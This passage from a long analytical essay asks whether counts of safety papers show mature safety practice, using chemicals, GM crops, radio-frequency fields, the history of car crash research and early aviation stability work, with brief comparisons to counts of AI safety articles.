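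The 8,926 links to lead don't show that lead is safe. The total for all chemicals is just as poor a sign of safety, because it doesn't show how many chemicals have gone untested. In the early 1980s the US National Research Council found that 78% of the most commonly produced industrial chemicals had not had even minimal toxicity testing, and later reviews found little improvement.

### Hazard research on new technologies

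Hansen and Gee asked whether funders had learned from these old cases and were studying new technologies earlier. They added up spending across the EU's research programmes, relying on the European Commission's own classification of what counted as hazard research.

| Technology | Development funding | Hazard research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | €4.9 billion | €112 million | 2.3% |
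| Biotechnology | €7.4 billion | €273 million | 4% |
| Information and communication technology | €18.8 billion | €17.7 million | 0.09% |

They put the share for all technologies together since the mid-1990s at 0.6%. Several of these figures are probably too low. For biotechnology, information technology and the overall total, the hazard spending under the seventh programme covers only its first three rounds of grants, while the development funding covers the whole budget. The information technology figure also includes only research on electromagnetic fields, so it excludes studies of, say, the safety of medical software.

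Hansen and Gee recommend spending 5–15% on hazards. They admit that any such figure is somewhat arbitrary, and they know of no comparable shares for asbestos, leaded petrol or the other historical cases. Without those shares, no one can check whether a higher share was associated with less harm.

It is better to compare safety spending with the cost of the work to be done than with the development budget. Rejeski, who wrote about the delay between selling nanotechnology products and understanding their risks, cites an estimate that assessing just 190 nanomaterials then in production would cost from $249 million, with optimistic assumptions about the hazards and streamlined tests, to almost $1.2 billion, with a fuller set of tests. The €112 million that the EU spent on nanotechnology hazards would not have covered even the lower figure, whatever share of the development budget it represented.

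### Genetically modified crops

In the debate over GM crops, people have used the number of studies as an argument for safety. *With 2000+ global studies affirming safety, GM foods among most analyzed subjects* (2013), an article on the advocacy website Genetic Literacy Project, describes a review by Nicolia and colleagues. These Italian scientists catalogued 1,783 studies from 2002 through 2012 on the safety and environmental effects of GM crops, which the article calls "a staggering number". Agri-Réseau's French-language summary of the same review (2013) presents the catalogued documents as having established the scientific consensus on the main safety questions.

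Nicolia and colleagues themselves concluded, from what the studies found, that research so far had not detected any significant hazard directly connected with the use of GM crops. If the results had been different, a catalogue of 1,783 studies could equally have shown a significant hazard, as the articles on lead do.

The headline also wrongly implies that every item is a test that the crops passed. The catalogue includes reviews, opinions and reports as well as original research, so some findings appear in it more than once. In Agri-Réseau's breakdown, 312 of the items, or 17.5%, come under GM food and feeding, and 305 come under traceability, which means following GM material through the food chain. A better method for detecting modified maize in flour is useful to regulators, but it isn't evidence that the maize is safe to eat.

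Hilbeck and colleagues raise this objection against a different list, a blog's collection of more than 600 safety assessments, and against claims of scientific consensus in general. They say that many of the listed studies are not toxicological feeding studies. Some measure milk yield or weight gain, which matter to farmers, and others analyse the crop's composition or its effects on the environment. Many of the feeding studies are short compared with an animal's life, and some report signs of toxicity. They also argue that nobody has done epidemiological studies of how eating GM food affects human health, and that nobody could do so in North America while such food went unlabelled and unmonitored.

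They make a similar case against a report on a decade of EU-funded GMO research that others cite as proof of safety. The report's section on food safety refers to five published animal feeding studies, none of which tested a food on the market or looked for effects beyond 90 days.

Hilbeck and colleagues' own evidence has weaknesses. They quote a review that found about as many research groups reporting serious concerns as reporting safety, but counting groups is no better than counting papers when some studies are much stronger than others. Counting the more than 300 people who signed their statement has the same problem. They also cite alarming results from a long-term rat study that one journal published and later retracted, and that another journal then republished. Hilbeck and colleagues claim only that the evidence is too scarce and contradictory to settle whether GM crops are dangerous.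 A reader could accept all their criticisms of the list and still agree with Nicolia and colleagues that no significant hazard has turned up.

The number of studies does count for something, provided that the studies don't share the same faults. Suppose that N studies estimate the same effect, each with its own random error of typical size s, and all with the same bias b. The typical error of their average is then:

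√(b² + s²/N)

If each study has a typical random error of 10 and all the studies share a bias of 5, in the same unit, the average of 25 studies has a typical error of about 5.4. With 2,500 studies it is still about 5.0, because averaging reduces the random errors but leaves the bias. For example, if every feeding study stops at 90 days, more of them will not reveal a harm that takes two years to appear. A few longer studies by independent laboratories would be more informative than hundreds more short ones. If the existing studies already differ in length, method and funding, their shared bias is likely to be smaller, and agreement among many of them is much more persuasive.

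### Radio-frequency fields

WHO makes a similar appeal to numbers on its page about electromagnetic fields. It says that about 25,000 articles were published over 30 years on non-ionising radiation, which has too little energy to knock electrons out of atoms. WHO acknowledges that some people feel more research is needed, but says scientific knowledge in this area is now "more extensive than for most chemicals".

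The figure covers the biological effects and medical applications of all non-ionising radiation, so only some of the articles concern the radio-frequency fields used by mobile phones. The comparison with chemicals also sets a low standard. Grandjean and colleagues found that several high-priority chemicals had no articles in ten years, so a subject can be better studied than most chemicals without being well studied. Although 25,000 articles is a large number, information technology had the smallest share devoted to hazard research in Hansen and Gee's figures.

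Elsewhere on the page, WHO gives better reasons for concluding that the evidence does not confirm any health effects from low-level exposure. If ordinary fields were strong causes of cancer, studies of human health would have shown it by now, because they are good at finding large effects. They are much worse at telling a small effect from none, so WHO wants cell experiments, animal experiments and studies of people to agree. It also acknowledges gaps that need more research. This reasoning depends on what sort of harm the studies could have detected, and it would be much the same if there were 15,000 articles.

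Only a small fraction of a literature may bear on a specific question. The newsletter Microwave News (2024) describes a WHO-commissioned review of whether radio-frequency fields cause oxidative stress, a form of chemical strain on cells. The reviewers identified 11,599 studies, of which only 56, or about 0.5%, met their criteria. Critics have disputed this review, and the excluded studies weren't necessarily bad, since most systematic reviews start with a broad search and discard much of what they find. But quoting 11,599 as the number of studies on the question would exaggerate the evidence about two hundredfold by the reviewers' standards.

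The later disputes have been about results. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of WHO, classified mobile phone radiation as a possible cause of cancer. Hansen and Gee report that the classification was controversial partly because it rested on only two large epidemiological studies. The agency's full 2013 review found some weak evidence for several effects, according to *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and the World Health Organization's programme*.

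Another WHO-commissioned review, this time of animal experiments, then found evidence that exposure increases cancer, according to Microwave News' *WHO Review Finds Cancer Risk in RF-Exposed Animals* (2025). The evidence was strongest for one type of heart tumour and one type of brain tumour. This conflicts with the stated views of WHO and most health agencies, though a result in animals doesn't establish the risk to people at everyday exposure levels. A Swedish government report of February 2026, listed in *Independent reports and statements* by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, identified no new established causal link between electromagnetic fields and health risks. A group of scientists and activists has called on WHO to scrap its work and start again, according to Microwave News (2025). These groups disagree about which studies to trust and how much weight to give them, and a few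 thousand more articles of the same kind would be unlikely to settle the disagreement.

### Writing about hazards before there is evidence

Some writing about a technology's dangers appears before there are any accidents, measurements or even products. If a company promises a headset that will soon read minds, an ethicist may assume it will work and ask how the law should protect private thoughts, and other ethicists may reply. All their papers count as research on risk, though nobody has checked whether the headset works. Worse, the papers may make the promise more believable and draw attention away from the hazards of products already on sale.

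The philosopher Alfred Nordmann has criticised such work as speculative ethics, and the historian Lee Vinsel has criticised writers who repeat the hype about a technology while seeming to oppose it. Much of the talk about a technology's future comes from the people promoting it, so it is a weak basis for knowledge of that future. This weakens the argument for anticipation that Nordmann sets out in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*: good governance prepares for what may go wrong, and everyone is talking about what emerging technologies might bring, so responsible innovation seems to need preparation based on knowledge of the future. If hype is driving a literature, its size should follow announcements and investment, and its papers should cite forecasts and one another more often than tests of existing systems.

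The defence is that waiting for evidence can mean waiting too long. *Social Control of Technological Risks* presents the best-known version of this problem, a dilemma described by the British historian of science David Collingridge. Early in a technology's development, people know too little about its harms to control them effectively, but the conditions that improve their knowledge often make control harder. Asbestos is an example of the harm that waiting can do. Hansen and Gee also warn against treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is no harm, an easy mistake when hardly anyone has looked for it.

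Defenders of anticipatory work don't usually claim to predict the future. In *anticipatory governance*, an approach first developed for nanotechnology, researchers write several plausible scenarios to identify conflicts of values and points where a technology could develop differently. *Researching the future* applies the method to human genome editing and treats the scenarios as tools for critical reflection, not forecasts. This answers the criticism that they predict falsely, but an unlikely scenario can still take up time that researchers might have spent on a likelier one.

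A stronger defence starts from what researchers already know about how a technology works. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* takes this approach to gene drives, which are genetic elements engineered to spread through a wild population by being inherited more often than chance would predict. The method is to assess how deeply and intensely a technology intervenes in nature, and then to identify what kinds of ignorance follow. Scientists can do this while the applications are still vague and changing course is relatively easy. They don't have to believe in the promised benefits, so the criticism of hype applies much less to them.

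*Responsibly shaping technology innovation for the energy transition* recommends anticipating early enough to have an effect and late enough to be useful. Researchers who follow this advice will publish many papers on hazards before anyone knows how to control them. They deserve credit for this, but the papers alone don't make safety practice more mature.

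## Automobile safety research before and after the Model T

Nobody seems to have counted the papers on car safety published before October 1908, when Ford began selling the Model T. Hardly anyone had yet studied how crashes injure people or how a car might protect them, so a count limited to such studies would probably be close to zero. But ETO's much wider definition of AI safety research includes work on ordinary malfunctions, and by that standard an article on unreliable brakes or dazzling headlights would count. The expected answer to the Model T question, "hardly any", depends on defining safety narrowly for cars and broadly for AI.

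### What people had written by 1908

Work on headlights began early. A panel led by the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on the Motor Vehicle* (1924) that road lighting had received attention for 25 years, which would mean since about 1899. The first powerful headlights burned acetylene gas. Other road users complained strongly about the glare, because most other vehicles had weak oil lamps or no lights.

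Motoring magazines covered danger along with other subjects that interested owners. Grace's Guide, a website on British industrial history, has an index to *The Motor* for 1906. It includes four entries on keeping a car clean, as well as entries on certificates for driving proficiency, an accident at a depot, and "casualties" in a London to Edinburgh run, which may have been breakdowns rather than injuries.

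Britain also held an official inquiry, the Royal Commission on Motor Cars. An officer of the Automobile Club prepared evidence for it naming dust as the chief cause of public feeling against the car, according to Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905). He represented motorists, so he had a reason to talk about dust rather than deaths. In October 1906 a member of Parliament, Mr Molteno, gave a different account of public feeling when he asked what the government would do about "numerous fatal accidents" (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1906).

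The commission had reported that July. The Spectator (1906) listed its main proposals, which dealt mostly with speed. It wanted to abolish the general limit of 20 miles per hour, let local authorities set a limit of 12 in towns and at dangerous corners, and limit heavy vehicles with hard tyres to 5. Two commissioners, including the Chief Commissioner of Police, opposed abolishing the general limit (The Spectator, 1906). Neither side could test its opinion against national accident figures, because the earliest year with such figures was 1909, according to The Spectator (1929). The government took no action at first. In 1909 it adopted the proposal that motorists should pay for the upkeep of the roads, according to Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions*.

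American statistics were no better. Nobody estimated the total number of miles driven until 1923, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. So when the Model T went on sale, people in both countries knew that cars killed, but not how often per mile.

### A subject without a name

The relevant writing was scattered. Engineers discussed brakes, lawyers and magistrates argued about speed, and newspapers reported deaths. Searching this writing today for "automobile safety" would miss most of it. Even the 1924 conference had eight committees, and only the one on the motor vehicle was chiefly about the car. The others covered statistics, traffic control, construction, city planning, insurance, education and public relations. In the late 1960s, *Systems Analysis and Traffic Safety*, an essay by a consultant at Arthur D. Little, still described safety as a constraint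 that road designers generally left unstated.

A low count for 1908 therefore wouldn't prove that people were indifferent. In *Four Paradigms* (2015), the historian Peter Norton criticises a similar mistake. Some historians have concluded that Americans of the 1920s were extraordinarily tolerant of road deaths, since they didn't respond as later generations would have. Norton thinks this misjudges one era by the standards of another.

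### Drivers, pedestrians and roads

Most of the people killed on American roads in the early twentieth century were pedestrians, and most of those pedestrians were children, according to History News Network's *Children Versus Cars*. At first the public and the courts held drivers responsible, and drivers involved in fatal accidents faced heavy fines and often manslaughter charges, with little apparent effect. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which follows Norton, calls this the "Safety First" period and the next, from the 1920s to the 1960s, "Control". In the second period, reformers tried to manage traffic through engineering, education and law enforcement.

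Norton (2008), in *Fighting Traffic*, describes how Americans remade city streets for the car, socially as well as physically. People had to accept that a street was a place for fast traffic before pedestrians would keep out of its way. They came to accept this during the 1920s. In *Street Rivals*, Norton estimates that traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade.

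Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, chaired the 1924 conference, which the National Safety Council helped to organise. The conference's vehicle committee accepted that the vast majority of accidents had causes "other than mechanical", but it still found many faults in cars. In many cars, the brake and accelerator pedals were so close together that a driver could easily press both. Drivers could generally see well only within about 35 degrees of straight ahead. A vehicle approaching from a side road usually first appears at about 45 degrees, where a door pillar or side curtain often hid it.

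For brakes, the committee proposed that ordinary cars should be able to stop from 20 miles per hour within 50 feet on a dry, smooth road. The average deceleration in any stop is:

deceleration = speed² / (2 × stopping distance)

The proposed braking standard works out to a deceleration of a little over a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, which is gentle. Yet the committee wasn't sure how much improving brakes would help. Many vehicles with very moderate stopping ability had excellent safety records, which the committee attributed to drivers who knew how their brakes performed and allowed for it.

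The committee knew even less about crashes. Manufacturers had designed bumpers almost entirely to protect the car, and the committee had no evidence on whether they saved lives. It suspected that the height of bumpers made them dangerous to pedestrians and asked for a study. By then, sixteen years after the Model T was introduced, Americans had registered more than 17 million vehicles.

Psychologists, meanwhile, looked for accident-prone people, whose temperament or abilities supposedly led them into repeated accidents. But luck alone will give a few drivers more than their share of accidents. Suppose that 1,000 equally careful drivers average one accident each over some period. About 368 will have none, while about 264 will have two or more and account for 63% of all the accidents. To find a dangerous group, researchers have to show that the same people go on having accidents, or identify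 them by something other than their accidents.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Traffic Safety* (1967) records a symposium in April 1966 at which William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, summarised the research on alcohol and car crashes. He reported that alcohol was a cause of more than half of fatal crashes. In a California study, more than 60% of the people who died in accidents with substantial amounts of alcohol in their bodies also had cirrhosis of the liver. Haddon took this as evidence that the main problem was pathological drinkers rather than social ones.

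### From preventing crashes to surviving them

Researchers who studied drivers and roads mostly wanted to prevent crashes, but Hugh De Haven asked why some people survived them. He had lived through a mid-air collision and a 500-foot fall while training as a pilot in the First World War. Ralph Nader writes in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* that other pilots called De Haven's survival luck, but he began to connect pilots' head injuries with the rigid structures in their cockpits.

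In 1942 De Haven published an analysis of eight people who had survived falls, most from 50 to 150 feet. He found cases in newspaper clippings, calculated the forces and compared them with the injuries. According to Scroll.in, he was intrigued that a roof one woman fell onto had suffered more damage than she had.

The damage to the roof helps explain why she lived. If air resistance is ignored, a falling body gains speed according to v² = 2gh, where g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height. It then loses that speed over a stopping distance d, so that v² = 2ad, where a is the average deceleration. Combining the two gives:

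a / g = h / d

A person who falls 100 feet lands at about 55 miles per hour. The average deceleration is 1,200 times gravity if the body stops within an inch, but 100 times gravity if the surface gives way by a foot. Similarly, when a car hits a wall at 55 miles per hour, its front can crumple to give the motorist more distance to stop, provided that the space around the motorist stays intact.

De Haven studied eight people who had survived falls to learn what the human body could withstand. A single well-documented survivor is enough to disprove the belief that such an impact must kill. He could then argue that many common injuries came from objects that designers could move or reshape. The eight survivors are a very poor sample for estimating anyone's chance of surviving a fall, since De Haven left out the people who died.

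De Haven's work led to the founding of the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell University's medical college in 1942, and he directed the project until 1954. Cornell researchers later collected detailed records of car accidents, about 5,000 a year by 1966. B. J. Campbell, who led accident research at Cornell's aeronautical laboratory, told the symposium that even this modest sample had been enough to detect the benefits of some vehicle changes, provided they had a large effect and were nearly uniform across a manufacturer's cars. New York State received 400,000 accident reports a year, but Campbell thought state agencies used their records so poorly that nobody knew whether they were worth collecting. Police gathered the reports to decide who was at fault, and a driver who had fallen asleep was unlikely to admit it to them. Some drivers gave Cornell's researchers information that Campbell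 was certain they would have kept from the police.

Unlike De Haven, who had to estimate forces after the event, John Stapp, an American Air Force doctor, could control them. He ran experiments to find the limits of human tolerance to extreme acceleration, using himself as a subject, according to *Efficient 2D Neck Model for Simulation of the Whiplash Injury Mechanism*. *From monocausality to systems thinking* counts both these experiments and De Haven's work among the foundations of injury research. Other foundations came from medicine. In 1949 a researcher named Gordon analysed injuries as epidemics, with seasons, trends over time and unequal effects on different groups, according to *Injuries are not accidents*.

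Haddon brought these ideas together by dividing an accident into three phases. Before the crash, the driver, the vehicle and the road all affect whether it happens. During the crash, design largely determines whether the impact injures people. Afterwards, the speed and quality of medical care affect who lives. He later combined the phases with four factors (the person, the vehicle, and the physical and social surroundings) in a twelve-box table now called the Haddon matrix. Public health researchers also use it for very different emergencies, as in *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies for terrorist subway bombings*.

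The division shows that a driver's mistake may start a crash while the steering column kills him. So even if drivers cause most crashes, it doesn't follow that safety programmes should concentrate on them, though Haddon heard that argument constantly. He cited a conservative estimate that steering assemblies had fatally injured at least a quarter of a million of the roughly half a million drivers who had died on American roads. He wanted cars with outer structures that crumpled, passenger compartments that didn't, doors that stayed shut, interiors designed to do less harm when people hit them, and restraints such as seat belts. He credited manufacturers with improving door latches and hinges since the mid-1950s.

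### How reviewers judged the literature in the 1960s

By the early 1960s people were writing a great deal about road safety. Sports Illustrated's *The Safety Enigma* (1962) reported that Americans had never said or done so much about traffic accidents, which were killing 38,000 of them a year. The Automobile Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, issued a review of American and foreign research, Arthur D. Little's *The state of the art of traffic safety* (1966). Its bibliography fills the last 260 of its 624 pages, which would be 2,600 items at even ten entries to a page.

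Haddon, who had edited a collection on accident research with Edward Suchman and David Klein in 1964, thought that much of this activity had little scientific support. He told the symposium that there was hardly any evidence that the long-running campaigns to change drivers' behaviour prevented crashes. Although alcohol was involved in about half of fatal crashes, nobody had studied whether any programme against drunk driving worked. He added that some of these measures might work well, because hardly any studies had tested them.

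Campbell had a similar complaint about statistics. State tabulations clearly showed that more accidents happened at weekends, but he wasn't sure that anyone had learned much else from them. They usually didn't record an accident's location precisely enough for a researcher to study the road. Nobody knew how often tyres failed or whether they failed more than they used to, so people who wanted to do nothing could truthfully say that no statistics showed a problem. Campbell was just as critical of reformers who demanded expensive changes based on few facts.

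Both men thought that basic questions had gone unasked despite a large amount of writing and record-keeping. As researchers calling for more research, they had an interest in saying so. But Haddon didn't want to wait for that research, because he believed engineers already knew how to build much safer cars than manufacturers were selling. He objected that some knowledge went unused while governments and safety groups kept running untested programmes.

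Nader, a lawyer, took the case against car design to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). Until then, the usual response to road deaths had been to educate road users, and attention to the vehicle had not been very effective, according to *Road manslaughter*. In September 1966 President Johnson signed two laws. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles, and the Highway Safety Act required the states to run comprehensive safety programmes. Haddon became head of both agencies that carried out the laws.

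The second law also required driver education, though its value was still in doubt. The Harvard Crimson's *Findings and Conclusions* quotes a 1968 conclusion that existing knowledge offered "no certainty, and much doubt" that the return would match the enormous investment.

American motoring in 1966 therefore had a substantial safety literature but poor safety practice, which weakens any inference from the volume of research to maturity. This is only one case, but the literature on this one technology grew from small to large without carmakers controlling a hazard as obvious as the steering column.

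### Death rates and the volume of research

The figures below come from the longest American record of road deaths, the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 751 | 40.59 |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
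| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

The death rates before 1923 are the least reliable because they depend on later estimates of mileage. FHWA's totals for 1904 imply that the average vehicle covered about 13,600 miles that year, compared with about 11,100 in 2024. That is hard to believe of early cars on bad roads. If they covered less, the true death rates were even higher.

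Road deaths equal miles driven multiplied by the death rate per mile, so they can rise while driving becomes safer. Between 1908 and 1937, miles driven grew 146-fold and the rate fell by about two-thirds, so deaths rose about fiftyfold. Deaths fell during the Second World War mostly because Americans drove less. They drove 38% fewer miles in 1943 than in 1941, and road deaths fell by 40%, with very little change in the rate.

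From 1923 to 1961 the rate fell by an average of 3.7% a year. The first federal vehicle standards came in 1968, so they can't explain that decline. Better roads explain some of it, and Haddon himself credited modern highway design with a substantial reduction in crashes. Brakes, steering and headlights also improved, and from 1926 the states had a model traffic code to copy. Road users changed too. Adults who had grown up with cars knew how to judge a car's speed, and children gradually stopped playing in the street.

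This last change makes the death rate harder to use as a measure of safety practice. Fewer children are killed when fewer are in the street, even if driving and cars are no safer. Part of the fall in the death rate may therefore have come from pedestrians giving up the street. How much is unclear, because no one kept the records needed to separate the effects of emptier streets, better roads and better cars.

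The rate then rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, while the public, the press and researchers were paying more attention to road safety than ever. They were probably reacting to the number of deaths, which rose by 40%. Over those five years alone, safety writing increased as the roads became more dangerous.

From 1966 to 2000 the rate fell by an average of 3.7% a year, the same pace as before the laws. The standards may still have helped, because the earlier sources of improvement may have been running out, as the rise of the early 1960s suggests, and without new ones the rate might have levelled off. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* credits the federal standards of 1968 to 1984 and manufacturers' later voluntary improvements with most of the reduction that came from vehicle changes in the last third of the century. It also cites estimates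 that state laws save 10,000 American lives a year by increasing seat belt use. The physicians Claire Straith and C. J. Strickland advocated seat belts and padded dashboards in the 1930s, but no state required car passengers to wear belts until New York did in 1984.

Some research did make roads much safer, and *Traffic Safety* (2023), a textbook chapter, describes a dramatic increase in knowledge about the causes of crashes and how to carry out successful policies. But the benefits came from particular findings, often long after publication, and have not risen and fallen with the number of papers. *Structural anatomy and temporal trends of road accident research* (Haghani, Behnood and colleagues, 2021) found that work on crash frequency and the severity of drivers' injuries had notably intensified since 2015. Over that time the death rate first rose, reaching 1.38 in 2021. It has since fallen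 to 1.10 for 2025, according to *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026). The early estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (Fox 32 Chicago, 2026). Road designers and operators still often ignore the evidence. *On the relationship between road safety research and the practice of road design and operation* (2019) calls that relationship often dysfunctional, and argues that road users are entitled to evidence-based practice and don't get it.

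Haghani and colleagues also estimated that the scholarly literature on road accidents had passed 25,000 items by 2020, after about fifty years of research. ETO found about 30,000 AI safety articles from only six years. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different databases and definitions, but it is fairer than the Model T question because both figures come from modern counts of research. The American road death rate fell by about 72% during that half century of road research. AI safety researchers have no comparable measure of what their articles have achieved, though an accelerationist could take the larger number of articles as good news for AI.

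## Safety research in early aviation

Much of the research that made early aircraft safer was also needed to make them fly, because an aircraft that its pilot could not balance usually came down within seconds. Car manufacturers, by contrast, sold cars for decades before they did much about crash injuries, because a car with weak brakes and a rigid steering column could still carry its owner to work.

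Octave Chanute, an American engineer who had built gliders, treated safety and stability as one problem. In September 1901, while introducing Wilbur Wright to the Western Society of Engineers, he said that people had to solve the problem "of safety or that of stability" before putting a motor on a flying machine. Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, said that people already knew how to build wings and engines good enough for flight, but still couldn't balance and steer a machine in the air.

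### Stability, control and the death of Lilienthal

An aircraft is stable if it returns to steady flight after a gust without the pilot's help. Control is the pilot's ability to change what the aircraft is doing. The two conflict, because an aircraft that strongly resists disturbance also resists the pilot's inputs. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* compares this with training wheels, which make a bicycle stable but so hard to manoeuvre that children discard them once they can ride.

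The air pushes on a wing as if all the force acted at one point, the centre of pressure. The nose rises if this point is ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity and drops if it is behind. The centre of pressure moves whenever the wing meets the air at a new angle, so the pilot has to keep bringing the two points back together.

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, controlled his gliders by shifting his body as he hung from them. He made about 2,000 glides in five years, which the Wrights estimated came to only five hours in the air. The worst danger came when a glider pitched up and lost its forward speed, because it then tended to dive almost vertically whatever he did. He died after a fall in 1896. Percy Pilcher, an English engineer who used the same method, died when his glider collapsed during a demonstration. Wright acknowledged that weak structures, rather than poor control, may have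 caused both deaths, but he thought the accidents had convinced people working on flight that they needed a better way to control their machines.

Orville later recalled that the brothers "at once set to work" when they heard of Lilienthal's death. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, events moved more slowly, and Wilbur didn't write to the Smithsonian Institution for information until May 1899. In a 1920 statement quoted in Centennial of Flight's *The death of Lilienthal*, Orville said only that the death increased their interest and sent them looking for books.

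### The Wrights' method

Most earlier designers wanted an aircraft that would right itself. They commonly set the wings in a shallow V, which restores balance in calm air. Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, explain that this arrangement upset the machine in wind. The brothers therefore gave up on self-righting and gave the pilot stronger controls instead. The pilot could twist the wings so that one side met the air at a greater angle than the other, and could raise or lower the nose with a horizontal rudder in front. They expected this to work on large machines, where shifting the pilot's body would not. The force of a gust and the force a twisted wing can produce both grow with wing size and wind speed, while the pilot's weight stays the same.

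The Wright brothers also thought Lilienthal had practised too little, and looked for a way to practise for hours without much danger. They planned to fly a glider on a rope in a steady wind, close to the ground, with a pilot on board. When they tried this at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1900, the glider needed far more wind than they had calculated, so they flew it as an unmanned kite and worked the controls with cords. Later, they refused to glide on a day when the wind was blowing at 25 miles per hour, and made about a dozen low glides down a sand hill the next day. They got about two minutes of practice that year.

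The 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, twice as much as Lilienthal's. In one glide it climbed until it lost all forward speed, as Lilienthal's had done. The pilot turned the front rudder as far as it would go and moved his body slightly forward, and the glider settled to the ground without damage. The same thing happened a few glides later, and he recovered again.

The glider's lift was barely a third of what they had calculated. The formula they used was:

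lift = k × S × V² × c

Here k is the pressure of a wind of one mile per hour on a square foot of flat surface facing it, S is the wing area, V is the wind speed, and c is the ratio of the wing's lift to the pressure on a flat surface of the same size. Wright estimated that their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, that the accepted value of k was at least 20% too high, and that Lilienthal's value of c was nearly 50% too high. Correcting these errors would reduce the calculated lift to about 42% of its original value (0.76 × 0.83 × 0.67). Placing one wing above the other reduced the lift somewhat further, so the estimates roughly account for the shortfall.

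Published research had also explained one hazard only in part. Lilienthal had warned that on a deeply curved wing the centre of pressure could suddenly move backward at small angles, but he seems never to have established how shallow a curve had to be to avoid this. The Wrights assumed their curve was safe. Two colleagues suggested it might not be, but the brothers didn't believe them until they flew one wing as a kite and watched its front edge pull downward in a strong wind.

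After two years, the Wright brothers stopped relying on other people's figures. They built two testing machines, including a small wind tunnel, and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at 19 angles each, taking roughly 900 readings. They found that a square plate produced more pressure at 30 degrees than at 45, which contradicted all the earlier measurements. To check this, they built a weather vane with two plates that would point straight into the wind only if the old figures were right, and it did not point straight. Their next glider made nearly 1,000 flights in September and October 1902, some in winds of 36 miles per hour.

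They designed a powered machine only after that. They put the motor to one side of the pilot so that it couldn't fall on him in a headfirst crash, and fitted skids to stop the machine from rolling over on landing. When the motor turned out to be stronger than expected, they used the extra power to carry 150 pounds of reinforcement and other additions. Orville made the first flight, which lasted 12 seconds, on 17 December 1903. The problem of balance remained. In tight turns the machine sometimes rolled over whatever the pilot did, and the brothers didn't fully fix this until September 1905.

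How much of this was safety research depends on the definition. A definition as broad as the one ETO uses for AI would include nearly all of it. One limited to measures meant only to protect the pilot would include the skids and the position of the motor but not the wing measurements. Under either definition, a count of papers would have missed much of the work. In 1908 the brothers still had not published their laboratory results, and said they expected to do so when business took less of their time.

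### Theories of stability and how designers used them

Mathematicians were working on the same problem. In 1904 the British mathematician G. H. Bryan and his colleague W. E. Williams published an analysis of how a glider pitches up and down after a small disturbance. They wrote the disturbance as a sum of terms that grow or shrink at rates λ, which satisfy:

Aλ⁴ + Bλ³ + Cλ² + Dλ + E = 0

The values of A to E depend on the glider's speed, weight and shape. If every solution has a negative real part, the disturbance dies away and the glider is stable. If A is positive, a designer can confirm stability without solving the equation by checking that B, C, D and E are also positive and that BCD − AD² − B²E is greater than zero. In 1911 Bryan published a fuller theory that also covered rolling and turning.

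Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, used a simpler argument in 1908. Suppose that a wing always meets the air at the same angle and that an aircraft loses no energy. If it dips a small distance z below its level path, it gains speed, and V² rises by 2gz, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Since lift is proportional to V², the extra lift pushes the aircraft upward with an acceleration of 2g²z/V². It climbs past its original height, slows down and sinks again. The time for one full swing is:

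period = √2 × π × V / g

The period of the oscillation would be about 6 seconds at the Wrights' first airspeed of about 45 feet per second. At 100 miles per hour it is about 20 seconds, which gives a pilot plenty of time to correct the oscillation.

Bryan's theory was too mathematical for most designers. For his part, Bryan asked writers on aeronautics to state their mathematics more clearly in a letter headed *Flight of Birds and the Conquest of the Air* (1910), and traced one dispute to a confusion of force with horsepower. His theory had more influence on laboratories, where it guided wind-tunnel tests at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1912 and 1913 and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1915 and 1916. The MIT tests showed that the Curtiss JN-2, a forerunner of the "Jenny" in which thousands of Americans learned to fly, was unstable over part of its speed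 range.

But designers couldn't learn from either the theory or the tests how much stability to aim for. By the late 1910s, researchers generally agreed that an aircraft should be stable but not too stable. Pilots were less convinced. French monoplane pilots had once asked for aircraft with no stability in pitch, because stable ones moved too violently in gusts. The Sopwith Camel, a successful British fighter of the First World War, was unstable, and so was the Jenny. After two years of flight tests at an American government laboratory, an engineer and a test pilot reported in 1921 that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable aircraft from an unstable one if the controls were light.

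By 1935 hardly any engineer would have defended an unstable design. Invention & Technology attributes the change to new demands on pilots. Flights had become longer and more tiring, landings were faster, and pilots flew through cloud by their instruments and took their hands off the controls to work the radio. More research alone would not have settled how stable an aircraft should be, because the answer depended on how people used aircraft. The answer has since changed again for some fighters, which are deliberately unstable so they can turn quickly and have automatic controls that make them feel stable to the pilot.

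### Turning pilots' judgements into specifications

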